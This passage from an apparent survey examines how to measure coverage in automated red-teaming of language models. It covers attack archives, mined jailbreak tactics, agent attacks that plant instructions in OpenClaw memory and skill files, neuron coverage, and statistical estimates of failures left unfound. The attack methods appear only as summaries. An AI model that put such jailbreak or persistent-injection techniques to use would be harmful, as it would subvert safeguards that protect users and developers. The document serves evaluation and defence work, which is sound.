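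In the mapping experiment, scores changed abruptly at certain levels of authority framing, which is some evidence that the authority axis is relevant and worth including. It does not show that two axes are enough. The researchers acknowledge that their map loses information and that the failures probably vary along more dimensions.

One response is to write a much longer list. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes HARM, a system built around a taxonomy of eight broad risk categories, 71 axes, 274 smaller groups and 2,255 specific descriptors. The part on social bias came from an earlier project. GPT-4 generated the other categories by analogy, and the researchers refined the results. HARM combines these topics with six ways of asking, such as role play, false premises and moral dilemmas. GPT-3.5 wrote about 128,000 test questions,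 spread evenly over the descriptors.

The taxonomy's breadth revealed a gap that a short list of crimes and dangerous activities would have missed. On a sample of 24,250 questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a safety score of 97 out of 100 for unethical requests but only 76 for environmental and social ethics. However, the taxonomy is far more detailed about topics than about tactics. Zhang and colleagues also observed that GPT-4 excels at listing similar concepts within a topic. This helps fill out a known category, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 would notice a missing category. The paper claims comprehensive coverage in its introduction but says in its limitations that the taxonomy may not include all malicious intentions.

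The number of turns in a conversation affects whether a target fails, but neither HARM's taxonomy nor any of the grids described so far has an axis for it. The second half of the same study trained an attacker to continue the conversation after the opening question and ran 2,000 five-turn conversations with each of six models. The average safety score fell with every turn for four of the models, and fell and then rose for the other two.

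A list can also come from what people have already tried. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics from two public sets of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers started with single-turn conversations flagged by a moderation system and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model with only light safety training. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It recorded 105,438 uses, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of the tactics' definitions.

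By this count, the list of 35 was far from complete. Mining real conversations also turned up tactics that researchers had not systematically documented, such as hiding a harmful request in humour. But the count of 5,688 clusters depends on a similarity threshold of 0.75, and a looser threshold would give fewer. One could argue that most of the clusters are variants of familiar styles like role play. Embeddings of the definitions cannot settle this, because they do not show whether the same defence would stop two tactics.

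Even the mined list seems incomplete. The LMSYS logs contained 2,526 clusters of tactics and the WildChat logs 3,903, and the two combined had 5,688. If the grouping was the same each time, only about 740 clusters appeared in both, so roughly 70% of those in the LMSYS logs were missing from the larger WildChat list. More logs would probably add more tactics. The list also leaves out longer conversations, attacks the moderation system missed, and anything skilled attackers kept out of public chatbots.

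Longer lists make it more plausible that a grid includes the target's weaknesses, but they also make the grid impossible to fill. Combining the 5,688 clusters with HARM's 2,255 descriptors would give about 12.8 million cells, of which a search with 15,000 queries could fill at most 0.12%. A ten-by-ten grid is easy to fill largely because it leaves out so many combinations. Even the successful attacks that *WildTeaming at Scale* built from its mined tactics used only a small part of the list, between 39 and 61 clusters depending on the target. PAIR's used between 26 and 30.

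### Whether prompts match their labels

Rainbow Teaming has no step that checks whether a prompt fits the cell chosen for it. The judge that decides which prompt to keep is instructed to compare the target's replies and ignore the prompts. A prompt that doesn't use its assigned style will therefore replace the one in the cell if it draws a more harmful reply.

Samvelyan and colleagues wrote separate examples for each attack style, which gives the mutator some help in following its instructions. There is also indirect evidence that the prompts match their labelled risk categories, because Llama Guard counted only violations of the labelled category and still found failures in nearly all cells. There is no such check on the attack style. If 20 of the 100 prompts drifted into plain role play, the archive would still appear full, but up to 20 combinations would have no prompt that tests them.

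The mapping experiment follows the original MAP-Elites procedure and places each prompt according to its measured features. This removes the gap between instruction and result, but the label is only as good as the measurement. A numerical feature gives every text a value, even when the feature has no clear meaning for that text. GCG's prompts, for example, are often gibberish. In tests on Vicuna 7B, *WildTeaming at Scale* measured their perplexity at over 4,000, compared with about 9 for its own attacks. Perplexity is higher for text to which a language model assigns a lower probability. On GPT-OSS-20B, GCG's prompts filled 217 cells of the grid, nearly as many as MAP-Elites did, but they probably do not represent 217 meaningful combinations of framing.

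### One prompt for a whole cell

The prompt that an archive keeps for a cell is the most harmful one found there, not a typical one. If it causes a failure, the other prompts in the cell may still be harmless. If it does not, no other prompt the search tried there scored higher, which is better evidence that the cell is safe than passing a single random test.

A stored prompt would also be better evidence about its cell if similar prompts drew similar replies. The paper on the mapping experiment proposes that failures form continuous regions and are not scattered at random. On Llama-3-8B, scores are uniformly high across almost the entire map. On GPT-OSS-20B, cells scoring 1.0 sit among cells scoring close to 0, which suggests that a prompt is a poor guide to its neighbours there. The maps also show only the highest score in each cell, so two neighbouring cells can look equally dangerous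 even if 1% of the prompts in one cause failures and 90% of the prompts in the other do.

Cells also differ in how many realistic prompts belong in them. Prompts sampled at random without an archive landed in 33 cells on Llama-3-8B, 31 on GPT-5-Mini and only five on GPT-OSS-20B. If ordinary use is similarly concentrated, a few cells could account for most of the prompts the target receives, while hundreds of others contain prompts that hardly anyone would write. Filling 72% of the cells therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the inputs have been examined.

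Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether attacks work on more than one model, and their results also show how badly one prompt can represent a cell. They took complete archives built against one target and sent the prompts to another, counting a success if Llama Guard classified any of four replies as unsafe. Only 1% of the prompts developed against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B, compared with 95% of those developed against Llama 2-chat 7B itself.

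Both sets of archives fill the same 100 cells, for a cell coverage of 100%. A developer who tested Llama 2-chat 7B with the prompts developed against Mistral 7B would conclude that about 99 cells were safe, although nearly all of them contain attacks that work on Llama 2-chat 7B. This is probably because weak attacks worked on Mistral 7B, so the search rarely had to find stronger ones. Consistent with this, 64% of the prompts developed against Llama 2-chat 7B worked on Mistral 7B.

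### Cells without failures

The transfer test is an extreme case, because the Mistral archives were never adapted to Llama 2. A search run on the target itself gives much better evidence. Rainbow Teaming, for instance, favours cells where its prompts are weak, so a cell that still has no failure at the end has usually been searched more than most.

Llama-3-8B serves as a control in the mapping experiment. MAP-Elites found failures in 370 cells on Llama-3-8B with the same method and budget that found none on GPT-5-Mini, so the search could find failures where they were easy to find. PAIR and TAP also found none on GPT-5-Mini. Together, these results are good evidence that GPT-5-Mini is harder to attack in this way. They do not show that its cells are safe against a stronger attacker, just as success against Mistral 7B was little guide to how to attack Llama 2.

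On GPT-OSS-20B, a cell where one method found no failure can still be unsafe. PAIR found failures in 73 cells and MAP-Elites in 146, so MAP-Elites found failures in at least 73 cells where PAIR found none. If the two sets did not overlap, the methods would have found 219 unsafe cells in total, and MAP-Elites would have missed a third of them. The true number could be higher still, since both methods may have missed some of the same cells.

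The budget of 15,000 queries was also small for a grid of this size, averaging 24 per cell. If 1% of the prompts in a cell cause a failure, 24 prompts drawn at random from it will include none of them 79% of the time. An adaptive search may do better, because it uses scores to find promising prompts, or worse, because it keeps trying variations of the same idea.

Empty cells are a separate case because the search tested nothing there. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites left 231 cells empty, and it was still filling cells and finding failures when the budget ran out. Of the cells it filled, 94% contained a failure. If the empty cells are similar, about 217 of them would contain one too. Some may be impossible to fill, but there is no reason to regard the rest as safe.

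### How much depends on the judge

The number of failing cells can change greatly with the judge, even for the same prompts. In the JailbreakBench test by Samvelyan and colleagues, Llama Guard classified 66 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, on 41 of the 100 requests, while the benchmark's own classifier counted only eight, on seven requests. If each request is a cell, strict coverage is 41% with Llama Guard and 7% with the benchmark's classifier. A gap like this can occur even though Llama Guard generally agrees well with people.

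In the cybersecurity test, Samvelyan and colleagues built archives for four target models. An automatic test from the CyberSecEval benchmark classified all the prompts as successful. Human experts reviewed one archive per target and put the success rates at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. The search had used the same kind of test to choose its prompts, so it may have favoured prompts that exploited the test's mistakes. The two models with the lowest expert figures, Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B Instruct, were also the two that served as the judge during the search. That may be a coincidence, but a judge could well miss faults in answers like its own.

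Keeping the highest-scoring prompt in each cell makes false alarms more common. Suppose a target is completely safe, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies. After 24 independent attempts in a cell, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 38%.

On a grid of 625 cells, about 240 would appear to contain a failure. Real errors are not independent, so the number may differ, but an archive still collects the judge's mistakes along with the target's.

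The definition of failure also matters. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, distinguish between a reply that merely fails to refuse and one that would help someone cause harm. Their method divides a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, and tests whether the steps are in a workable order. On three of four benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled replies that earlier evaluations had labelled as successful attacks.

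They also tested judges on 154 replies from models that gave deliberately inaccurate answers instead of refusing. Five existing methods labelled between 57% and 96% of these replies as successful attacks, and the new method labelled 42%. The researchers did not check each reply's accuracy independently, so some of these labels may be correct. A useless answer can also still be unacceptable, because a target that tries to help with a crime but gets the details wrong has broken its rules. A developer could reasonably keep two versions of the archive, one for broken rules and one for usable harmful information, and they might differ in a large share of their cells.

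MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP recorded no failures on GPT-5-Mini, so false alarms cannot explain that result, but the judges may have missed some failures. The highest score in all three searches was 0.50, which is exactly the threshold, and only scores above it count as failures. GCG's highest score on GPT-OSS-20B was also 0.50. A step in the scoring scale is a plausible explanation for why separate searches reached the same round number and went no higher.

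The average score over GPT-5-Mini's filled cells was 0.472. Since none scored above 0.50, at least 70% must have scored more than 0.40, which puts most of the map just below the failure threshold. If a score of exactly 0.50 had counted as a failure, the search would have recorded some failures, possibly many. The researchers interpret the ceiling as a sign of strong alignment, which may be correct if replies that score 0.50 are typically cautious or evasive. Having people read a sample of these replies would help settle the question. The researchers call human validation an important next step because their two judge models may share biases.

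They also report that the number of failing cells on Llama-3-8B falls from 370 to 288 when a simple toxicity score replaces the full one. This adds little evidence of how much the judge matters, because the new average scores are 0.78 times the original averages for all three targets, to three decimal places. That suggests they were estimated rather than measured separately.

### The claim that survives

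In the mapping experiment, MAP-Elites found failures in 370 of 625 cells on Llama-3-8B, 146 on GPT-OSS-20B and none on GPT-5-Mini, using two particular judge models, a threshold of 0.5 and 15,000 single-turn queries. Other prompts in the remaining cells may still cause failures, and the grid does not show weaknesses that its two features do not capture.

The claim that some cells fail is better supported than the claim that the others are safe, because anyone can resend the stored prompts to the target and read the replies. A harmful reply is a real failure even if the axes are poorly chosen. If the prompt's label is wrong, that affects only where the developer looks for related failures. Concluding that the other cells are safe requires representative prompts and a strong enough search, and extending that conclusion to the whole input space also requires the right axes.

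Archives can also help developers compare versions of a model, as the paper on the mapping experiment proposes. If the same search finds 146 failing cells in one version and 20 in the next, the newer version probably resists this attacker better on this grid. The comparison is fairer if the second search starts from an empty archive, because the new version may simply have learned to refuse the stored prompts. Running several searches per version would also help, since a single search can miss many failing cells by chance.

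## Coverage criteria taken from software testing

Software testers can measure coverage as a share of a known total, which red-teamers lack. An ordinary program has a finite list of statements, and a tool can record which of them run during a test. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. Branch coverage is stricter because the tests must take both paths wherever the program can go one of two ways. The list comes from the program, so two testers with the same program and tests will get the same figure.

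Even 100% coverage does not prove that a program is correct. Suppose a function divides a restaurant bill by the number of guests. One test with four guests runs every statement, but the function still fails when the number is zero. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot to handle discounts, the tests can still reach 100% coverage because there is no discount code to run.

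The share of code that tests run is a poor measure of coverage for a language model. The code multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and it performs much the same operations for every prompt, so one harmless question would run nearly all of it. The model's behaviour depends on the numbers in those tables, which are set during training. Testers have therefore tried measuring coverage by combinations of input features or by activity inside the network.

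### Testing every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing begins with a list of factors, such as language and framing, and a few levels for each, such as English and French. The tests must include every combination of levels for any t factors, where t is usually between two and six. With three factors of two levels each, there are eight full combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair:

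| Test | Language | Framing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | direct | one turn |
| 2 | English | role play | several turns |
| 3 | French | direct | several turns |
| 4 | French | role play | one turn |

If the target fails whenever French and role play occur together, test 4 will reveal it. The tests will miss a failure that also requires several turns.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with ten levels each have a million (10^6) full combinations. Any two of the factors have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of levels, and each test contains only one of those pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. By the same argument, covering all triples takes at least 1,000 tests. Real test sets are often somewhat larger than these minimums.

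A test set that covers every pair can still leave most triples untested. The six factors form 20 groups of three, each with 1,000 possible triples of levels, for a total of 20,000 triples. Each test covers 20 triples, so 100 tests cover at most 2,000, or 10%.

### Whether failures involve few factors

Testing only pairs or triples of parameters is a good strategy if few failures depend on more than three, which is usually the case in ordinary software. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) summarises studies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried out between 1999 and 2004. One or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. In a web server, for example, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures. Two-parameter interactions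 caused another 30%, and three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90% in total.

According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, researchers have found no failure involving more than six factors. NIST therefore describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason. With six factors of ten levels, that would still take between 10,000 and a million tests, so the method helps most when there are many factors with few levels each.

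Slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, offer a possible explanation. They compare software failures with 7,685 conditional expressions from avionics code. The number of conditions per expression has a similar distribution to the number of factors per fault in untested software. If a programmer makes a mistake in a branch that runs only when three conditions hold, a test must meet all three to expose it.

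A language model has no such branches for its behaviour, so this explanation does not apply. Some of its failures seem to depend on two factors, like the combinations of framing and encoding that Mitra found. Others may depend on many factors. For instance, an optimised string of tokens may stop working if a few tokens change. None of the red-teaming studies discussed so far counts how many factors each failure depends on.

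A level also means something different in red-teaming than in software testing. An overlong file name may crash a server every time, but "role play" describes many prompts, and only some of them may cause a failure. As with the cells of an archive, one prompt is weak evidence about a pair of levels. If 10% of French role-play prompts cause a failure, it takes 29 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating the 100-test design 29 times to test every pair that often would take 2,900 tests.

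### AutoRedClaw

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) uses combinations of factors to organise attacks on agents such as OpenClaw. These agents keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files that they reload in later sessions. An attacker who gets a malicious instruction into one of the files can therefore influence the agent long afterwards.

The researchers list nine risk categories, such as credential theft, and twelve attack strategies, giving 108 pairings. They also distinguish five kinds of file and two stages of attack. An "inject" test checks whether outside content, such as a web page, can get the agent to store the instruction. A "trigger" test starts with the instruction already in the file and checks whether the agent acts on it.

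A language model writes each attack along with the files and web pages it needs. The program counts the samples for every combination of the four factors and tells the model to favour combinations with few samples. It also summarises recurring scenarios and phrasings for the model to avoid. The attacks are then tried on OpenClaw, and only those that succeed are kept.

Successful attacks soon reached more than 95 of the 108 pairings in the trigger stage and more than 65 in the inject stage. Li and colleagues write that this happened within the first 500 successful samples, but the caption of their graph counts generated samples, which fits the numbers better. After 1,500 generated samples, 46.1% of the trigger attacks and 20.1% of the inject attacks had succeeded. At those rates, 500 generated samples in each stage would yield about 230 and 100 successes. If n successes fall evenly at random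 into 108 pairings, the expected number of pairings reached is

108 × [1 − (107/108)^n],

or about 95 for 230 successes and 65 for 100. The lower figure for inject attacks may therefore reflect only their smaller number of successes, and does not show that the missing pairings are safe.

The researchers built a benchmark of 330 cases from these attacks, covering 100 of the 108 pairings. Coverage of larger combinations is necessarily lower. Risk, strategy and kind of file form 9 × 12 × 5 = 540 combinations, but only 300 cases involve these files, so at least 240 combinations have no case.

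Such combinations can matter. On OpenClaw, a strategy that spreads malicious instructions through the agent's memory succeeded in 19.0% of inject tests but 66.7% of trigger tests, so a developer who tried it only in the inject stage would have underestimated it. The pairings also depend on correct labels. The trial stage checks that the agent will encounter the attack and that the attack can succeed, but these checks do not establish that the attack uses its assigned strategy.

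### Learning which combinations to try

AutoRedClaw has few enough pairings to test them all, but *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from the WildTeaming project, which is far too many for this. Combining one request with one tactic gives about 670 million pairs, and adding a second tactic gives more than 8 trillion combinations. Each search had only 10,000 trials, too few to use every request once.

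The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, therefore train a small neural network to choose promising combinations. In each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random, and the network estimates each one's chance of success, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The program then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picks the combination with the highest score. The attacker turns it into a prompt, and the network learns from the judge's verdict. The program does not reuse combinations that succeed.

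Random scores give uncertain combinations a chance. Suppose one has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, and another has μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3. The second looks worse on average but will get the higher score about a quarter of the time. A setting that scales the uncertainty makes the search more exploratory or more aggressive. Zymet and colleagues compared both versions with random choice. The results for Llama-3-70B, using one tactic per attack, were:

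| Choice of combinations | Successes in 10,000 trials | Different requests among successes | Different tactics among successes | Average similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Exploratory | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |

The exploratory search found more successes than random choice, and from more distinct requests, with about the same similarity. The aggressive search found five times as many successes as random choice, but from only 22% more requests. The trade-off was much the same with two other open models.

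An adaptive search finds more failures than random choice, but the combinations it leaves untried are harder to interpret. It may skip one because the network wrongly predicts that the attack won't work. Random choice gives a simple estimate for the whole list. Its success rate of 8.8% suggests that this attacker would succeed, as scored by this judge, on roughly 8% to 9% of the combinations that pass the study's filter for off-topic attacks.

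Both searches stay within the lists, except where the attacker improvises. Successful attacks from the exploratory search fell into 14 groups of requests and nine families of tactics. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out that these groups and families match categories already documented in the original data.

### Neuron coverage

The other substitute looks inside the target. A neuron in a neural network produces a number, its activation, for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test:

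neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t on at least one input) ÷ (all neurons measured).

This resembles statement coverage, because the network supplies a finite list that testers did not have to invent. But a statement either runs or does not, whereas here testers have to choose the threshold t. They also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed models.

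Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested whether jailbreaks activate neurons that ordinary queries do not. They used four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. Starting from 1,500 ordinary queries, they added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 jailbreaks. In the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16% of its earlier value, and the jailbreaks raised it by 15.23%.

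Paraphrases are an easy comparison, since they are meant to add little. A fairer test kept the total at 1,500 queries and replaced 500 ordinary ones with jailbreaks. Coverage in the attention layers still rose by an average of about 11% across the four models. When the replacements were harmful requests without a jailbreak, this coverage hardly changed on average.

Jailbreaks therefore activate different neurons, but this may be because they are unusual texts. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in models without safety training and suggest that unusual templates may contribute to it. They did not include harmless prompts in equally strange templates. They also measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied, so the result is about kinds of prompt, not successful attacks.

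### Whether higher neuron coverage means more failures found

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) include the kind of control that was missing. They tested older language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, mostly on tasks such as classifying news. The failures they studied are wrong answers after small changes to the text, such as misspellings, so the study does not cover harmful replies.

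The classification experiments started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that caused errors or 5,000 similarly altered versions that did not. Both additions raised coverage by nearly the same amount, with the error-causing versions adding only about 0.3 percentage points more on average across several coverage measures and model types. Most of the increase thus came from adding new text, whether or not the model misclassified it.

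A test set can reach full neuron coverage without exposing a model's errors. In one experiment with a threshold of 0.25, the original texts activated essentially all of BERT's neurons. BERT had classified all of these texts correctly, but small changes to them still caused thousands of errors. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowered coverage to 83%, but no threshold marks the point at which testing is complete.

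Coverage measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets built from slightly altered copies of a few texts, and the measures ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification set-ups.

Both studies also used coverage to guide a search. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite five jailbreaks over five rounds and kept the versions that increased coverage most. By the fifth round, 32 jailbreaks had succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 12 when they chose versions at random. The test was small and exploratory, and the rewrites may share the same weakness.

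The larger test by Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts with each method:

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations outside the normal range | 1,815 |
| Activations above the normal range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Ordinary neuron coverage yielded 15 more errors, which could easily be chance. All three measures together yielded 456 more, an increase of 29%. The two measures that were more useful individually record activations outside the range seen in the training data, so they reward unusual inputs more directly. Zhou and colleagues left them out of their study because computing that range over all of a large model's training data would take too long.

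Higher neuron coverage can thus help a search find somewhat more failures, especially alongside other measures. The evidence does not support using neuron coverage to judge how many failures a finished test set has found, let alone how many remain.

### Which criterion gives a checkable statement

Anyone with the model, the tests and the threshold can check a claim such as "these prompts activated 90% of the measured neurons". The claim is precise, but activations are only weakly linked to failures.

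Combinatorial coverage lets a developer make a more useful claim, that every pair of levels on a given list occurs in at least one test. The developer can check this without access to the model's internals and can write a specific new test for each missing pair. But the claim describes the test set and, like a full archive, gives little evidence about unlisted factors or untested prompts. To provide information about the target, the developer also has to report how many prompts represented each combination, how many times each was tried, and how many failures the judge found.

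## Estimating the failures a search has not found

Coverage criteria measure how much of a known list the tests have reached. Ecologists have no complete list of the species in a rainforest, so they estimate how many a survey missed from how often it caught the others. The survey probably missed many species if most of those it caught turned up only once, and few if nearly all of them turned up dozens of times.

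Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer sends millions of generated inputs to other software to find crashes. Each input corresponds to a trapped animal, and the behaviour it triggers is its species. In his main example, a species is a path through the program's code, together with whether the input caused a crash. He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library for a week, and nothing crashed. The counts of rare paths still let him estimate how many paths the fuzzer could reach in total:

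estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

Here S is the number of kinds found in n inputs, f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Ecologists call this the Chao1 estimator. The 12-hour and 24-hour totals below follow from Böhme's counts.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
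| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

The 12-hour estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer went on to find 5,392 paths.

The number of paths seen only once also gives an estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path. After 12 hours, 447 of the 63.6 million inputs had taken a path that no other input took, which puts the chance at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million. A crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it takes a new path. Developers can report this upper limit even when the fuzzer finds nothing wrong, although, as Böhme notes, it applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

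### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next sample belongs to a kind not yet seen, is

missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

the share of samples whose kind appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their work on the German Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

If one of the n samples is set aside at random, its kind is missing from the other n − 1 only if that kind appeared once in the whole set. The share of samples whose kind appeared only once therefore measures how often one more sample adds a new kind, which is why the estimate works. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the estimate is nearly unbiased, with a bias of at most 1/n.

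Suppose developers draw 2,000 prompts independently from a fixed attacker. A judge checks the replies, and a grouping rule sorts the failures into kinds, with all harmless replies counted as one more kind. If 60 kinds of failure appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 60/2,000, or 3%, meaning that about three in every 100 further prompts should cause a new kind of failure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee for the size of the error. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, it is no larger than

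1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the limit is about 11 percentage points with 2,000 samples, so the guarantee allows any missing mass from 0 to about 14%. With 100,000 samples, the limit falls to about 1.6 points.

The typical error is much smaller, because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large samples, the average squared error is approximately

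(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)],

with f₁ and f₂ at their expected values. If 30 kinds appeared twice in the example, the square root of this is about half a percentage point. Even for the worst possible distribution, it would be about 1.8 points. A few thousand samples can therefore give a useful estimate, but a strict guarantee takes far more.

The same missing mass is compatible with very different numbers of unseen kinds. The 3% could consist of 60 kinds that each occur once in 2,000 prompts, or 30,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. The Chao1 formula would add 60 unseen kinds in this example, but ecologists designed it as a lower bound, and it is accurate only if the rare kinds are about equally common. In Böhme's tests on an XML library, the average results after 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but after 800 hours the fuzzer had found an average of 10,846.

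### What the samples must be like

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent samples, a source that stays the same, and a settled rule for what counts as one kind.

The estimate can take almost any value depending on the rule for grouping failures into kinds. For 2,000 different successful prompts, the estimated missing mass is 100% if every new wording counts as a new kind of failure, and zero if all failures count as one kind. Shelar and Desell grouped one set of 3,139 prompts in different ways and got between 10 and 463 groups. Researchers who choose the rule after seeing the counts can therefore choose the result. Judges' mistakes also distort the estimate, because a false alarm often looks like a rare kind of failure. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of 2,000 harmless replies, and each false alarm looks different, 20 of the kinds seen once will be mistakes.

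The Good-Turing formula assumes independent samples, which archive search does not produce. A full ten-by-ten archive with one prompt per cell contains 100 kinds, each seen once, so the formula gives a missing mass of 100% for any target. Counting every prompt the search tried, including the discarded ones, does not make the samples independent, because most prompts are altered copies of earlier ones.

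Novelty rewards change the source being sampled, which can inflate the estimate of missing mass. An attacker that can produce only 50 kinds of failure, and moves on to another kind after each success, will have seen every kind once after 50 successes. The estimated missing mass is then 100%, although nothing is left to find. Mode collapse causes the opposite error. As the attacker repeats itself, the share of kinds seen once falls, and the search appears nearly complete because the attacker has stopped exploring.

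Developers can avoid both problems by finishing training, then freezing the attacker and drawing fresh prompts from it independently. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues drew from their untrained attacker come close to this design. An estimate made this way is valid only for the frozen attacker. A low missing mass may mean that the attacker produces a narrow range of prompts or that the target has few kinds of failure, and a developer would need results from other attackers to tell which.

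### Corrections for adaptive search

Fuzzing researchers have studied this problem for years, because most modern fuzzers adapt too. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more, so its chance of finding a given path changes during the run. Böhme calls the effect on the estimates adaptive bias, and it can make a search look finished too early. In one run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to have levelled off at around 2,000, then jumped to around 2,500 after about 65 hours.

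Böhme tested the Chao1 estimates on six programs, with ten runs of each, and used the estimator's own result after 100 hours as the reference value. The estimates came within 10% of that value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. He concludes that the bias shrinks as the fuzzer runs longer. Because the reference came from the same estimator, the test could not reveal errors that were still present at 100 hours.

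The bias was also worst in the first 12 hours, when the fuzzer was improving fastest. Twelve hours was enough for about 64 million inputs in the image-library example, while the red-teaming searches described earlier mostly sent between 2,000 and a few hundred thousand prompts. So a red-teaming search might end long before the estimates stabilize.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing a correction from ecology called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its probability of entering the sample. If a survey was ten times as likely to include one animal as another, the first counts for a tenth as much. The paper also notes that fuzzing has an advantage over ecology because testers can compare their predictions with what the search finds later and use the difference to measure the bias.

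This type of correction seems possible in principle for a language-model attacker, because a program can calculate the probability of each prompt as the attacker writes it. But the probability of reaching a kind of failure depends on all the prompts that would cause it and on everything the search did before. The correction also can't recover kinds of failure that the search had no chance of reaching.

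At ESEC/FSE (2021), a software engineering conference, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz presented what they describe as the first probabilistic analysis of adaptive bias, and two new classes of estimators to deal with it. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) examine a proposal that the bias is smallest when the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. They note that researchers had struggled to test the proposal because they did not know the true totals. Red-teamers do not know the true totals either, so they have the same difficulty.

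Kalai and colleagues apply Good–Turing reasoning to the facts in a language model's training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a model that has not been fine-tuned to give wrong answers about at least 20% of birthdays. None of the red-teaming studies discussed so far reports a Good–Turing estimate of the failures it did not find.

### Comparing two searches

Another way to estimate the total number of failures is to run two searches and count the failures that both find. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

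Suppose that search A finds 40 kinds of failure and search B finds 30, including 12 that A also found. A found 12 of B's 30 kinds, or 40%. If B's kinds are a fair sample of all kinds, A has found about 40% of them, so there are about 100. In general,

estimated total = (kinds found by A × kinds found by B) ÷ (kinds found by both).

Together the searches found 58 kinds, so about 42 would remain undiscovered. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this calculation does not require independent prompts within each search, so both searches can be adaptive. But the searches must be independent of each other, and at least one of them must be about equally likely to find every kind.

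Searches usually violate the second condition, because some failures are easy for any attacker to find. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy kinds of failure and a 10% chance of finding each of 180 hard kinds. Two searches will each find about 36 kinds, and about 18 of those will be found by both. The estimated total is then 36 × 36/18 = 72 kinds, although there are 200.

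Shared blind spots affect the estimate even more. If both attackers write only single-turn English prompts, neither can find a failure that needs a long conversation or another language, and the estimate would be the same even if there were a thousand such failures. Two attackers built on the same language model, or two searches that use the same judge, probably share many blind spots. Unless the searches differ substantially, a low estimate is therefore weak evidence that few failures remain.

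The estimate can also be biased upward. If search B is rewarded for avoiding what search A found, the overlap shrinks for that reason alone, and the estimated total rises. The searches should therefore not share an archive or a history of past attacks. Both sets of results must also be grouped by the same rule, or matching failures will be counted as different.

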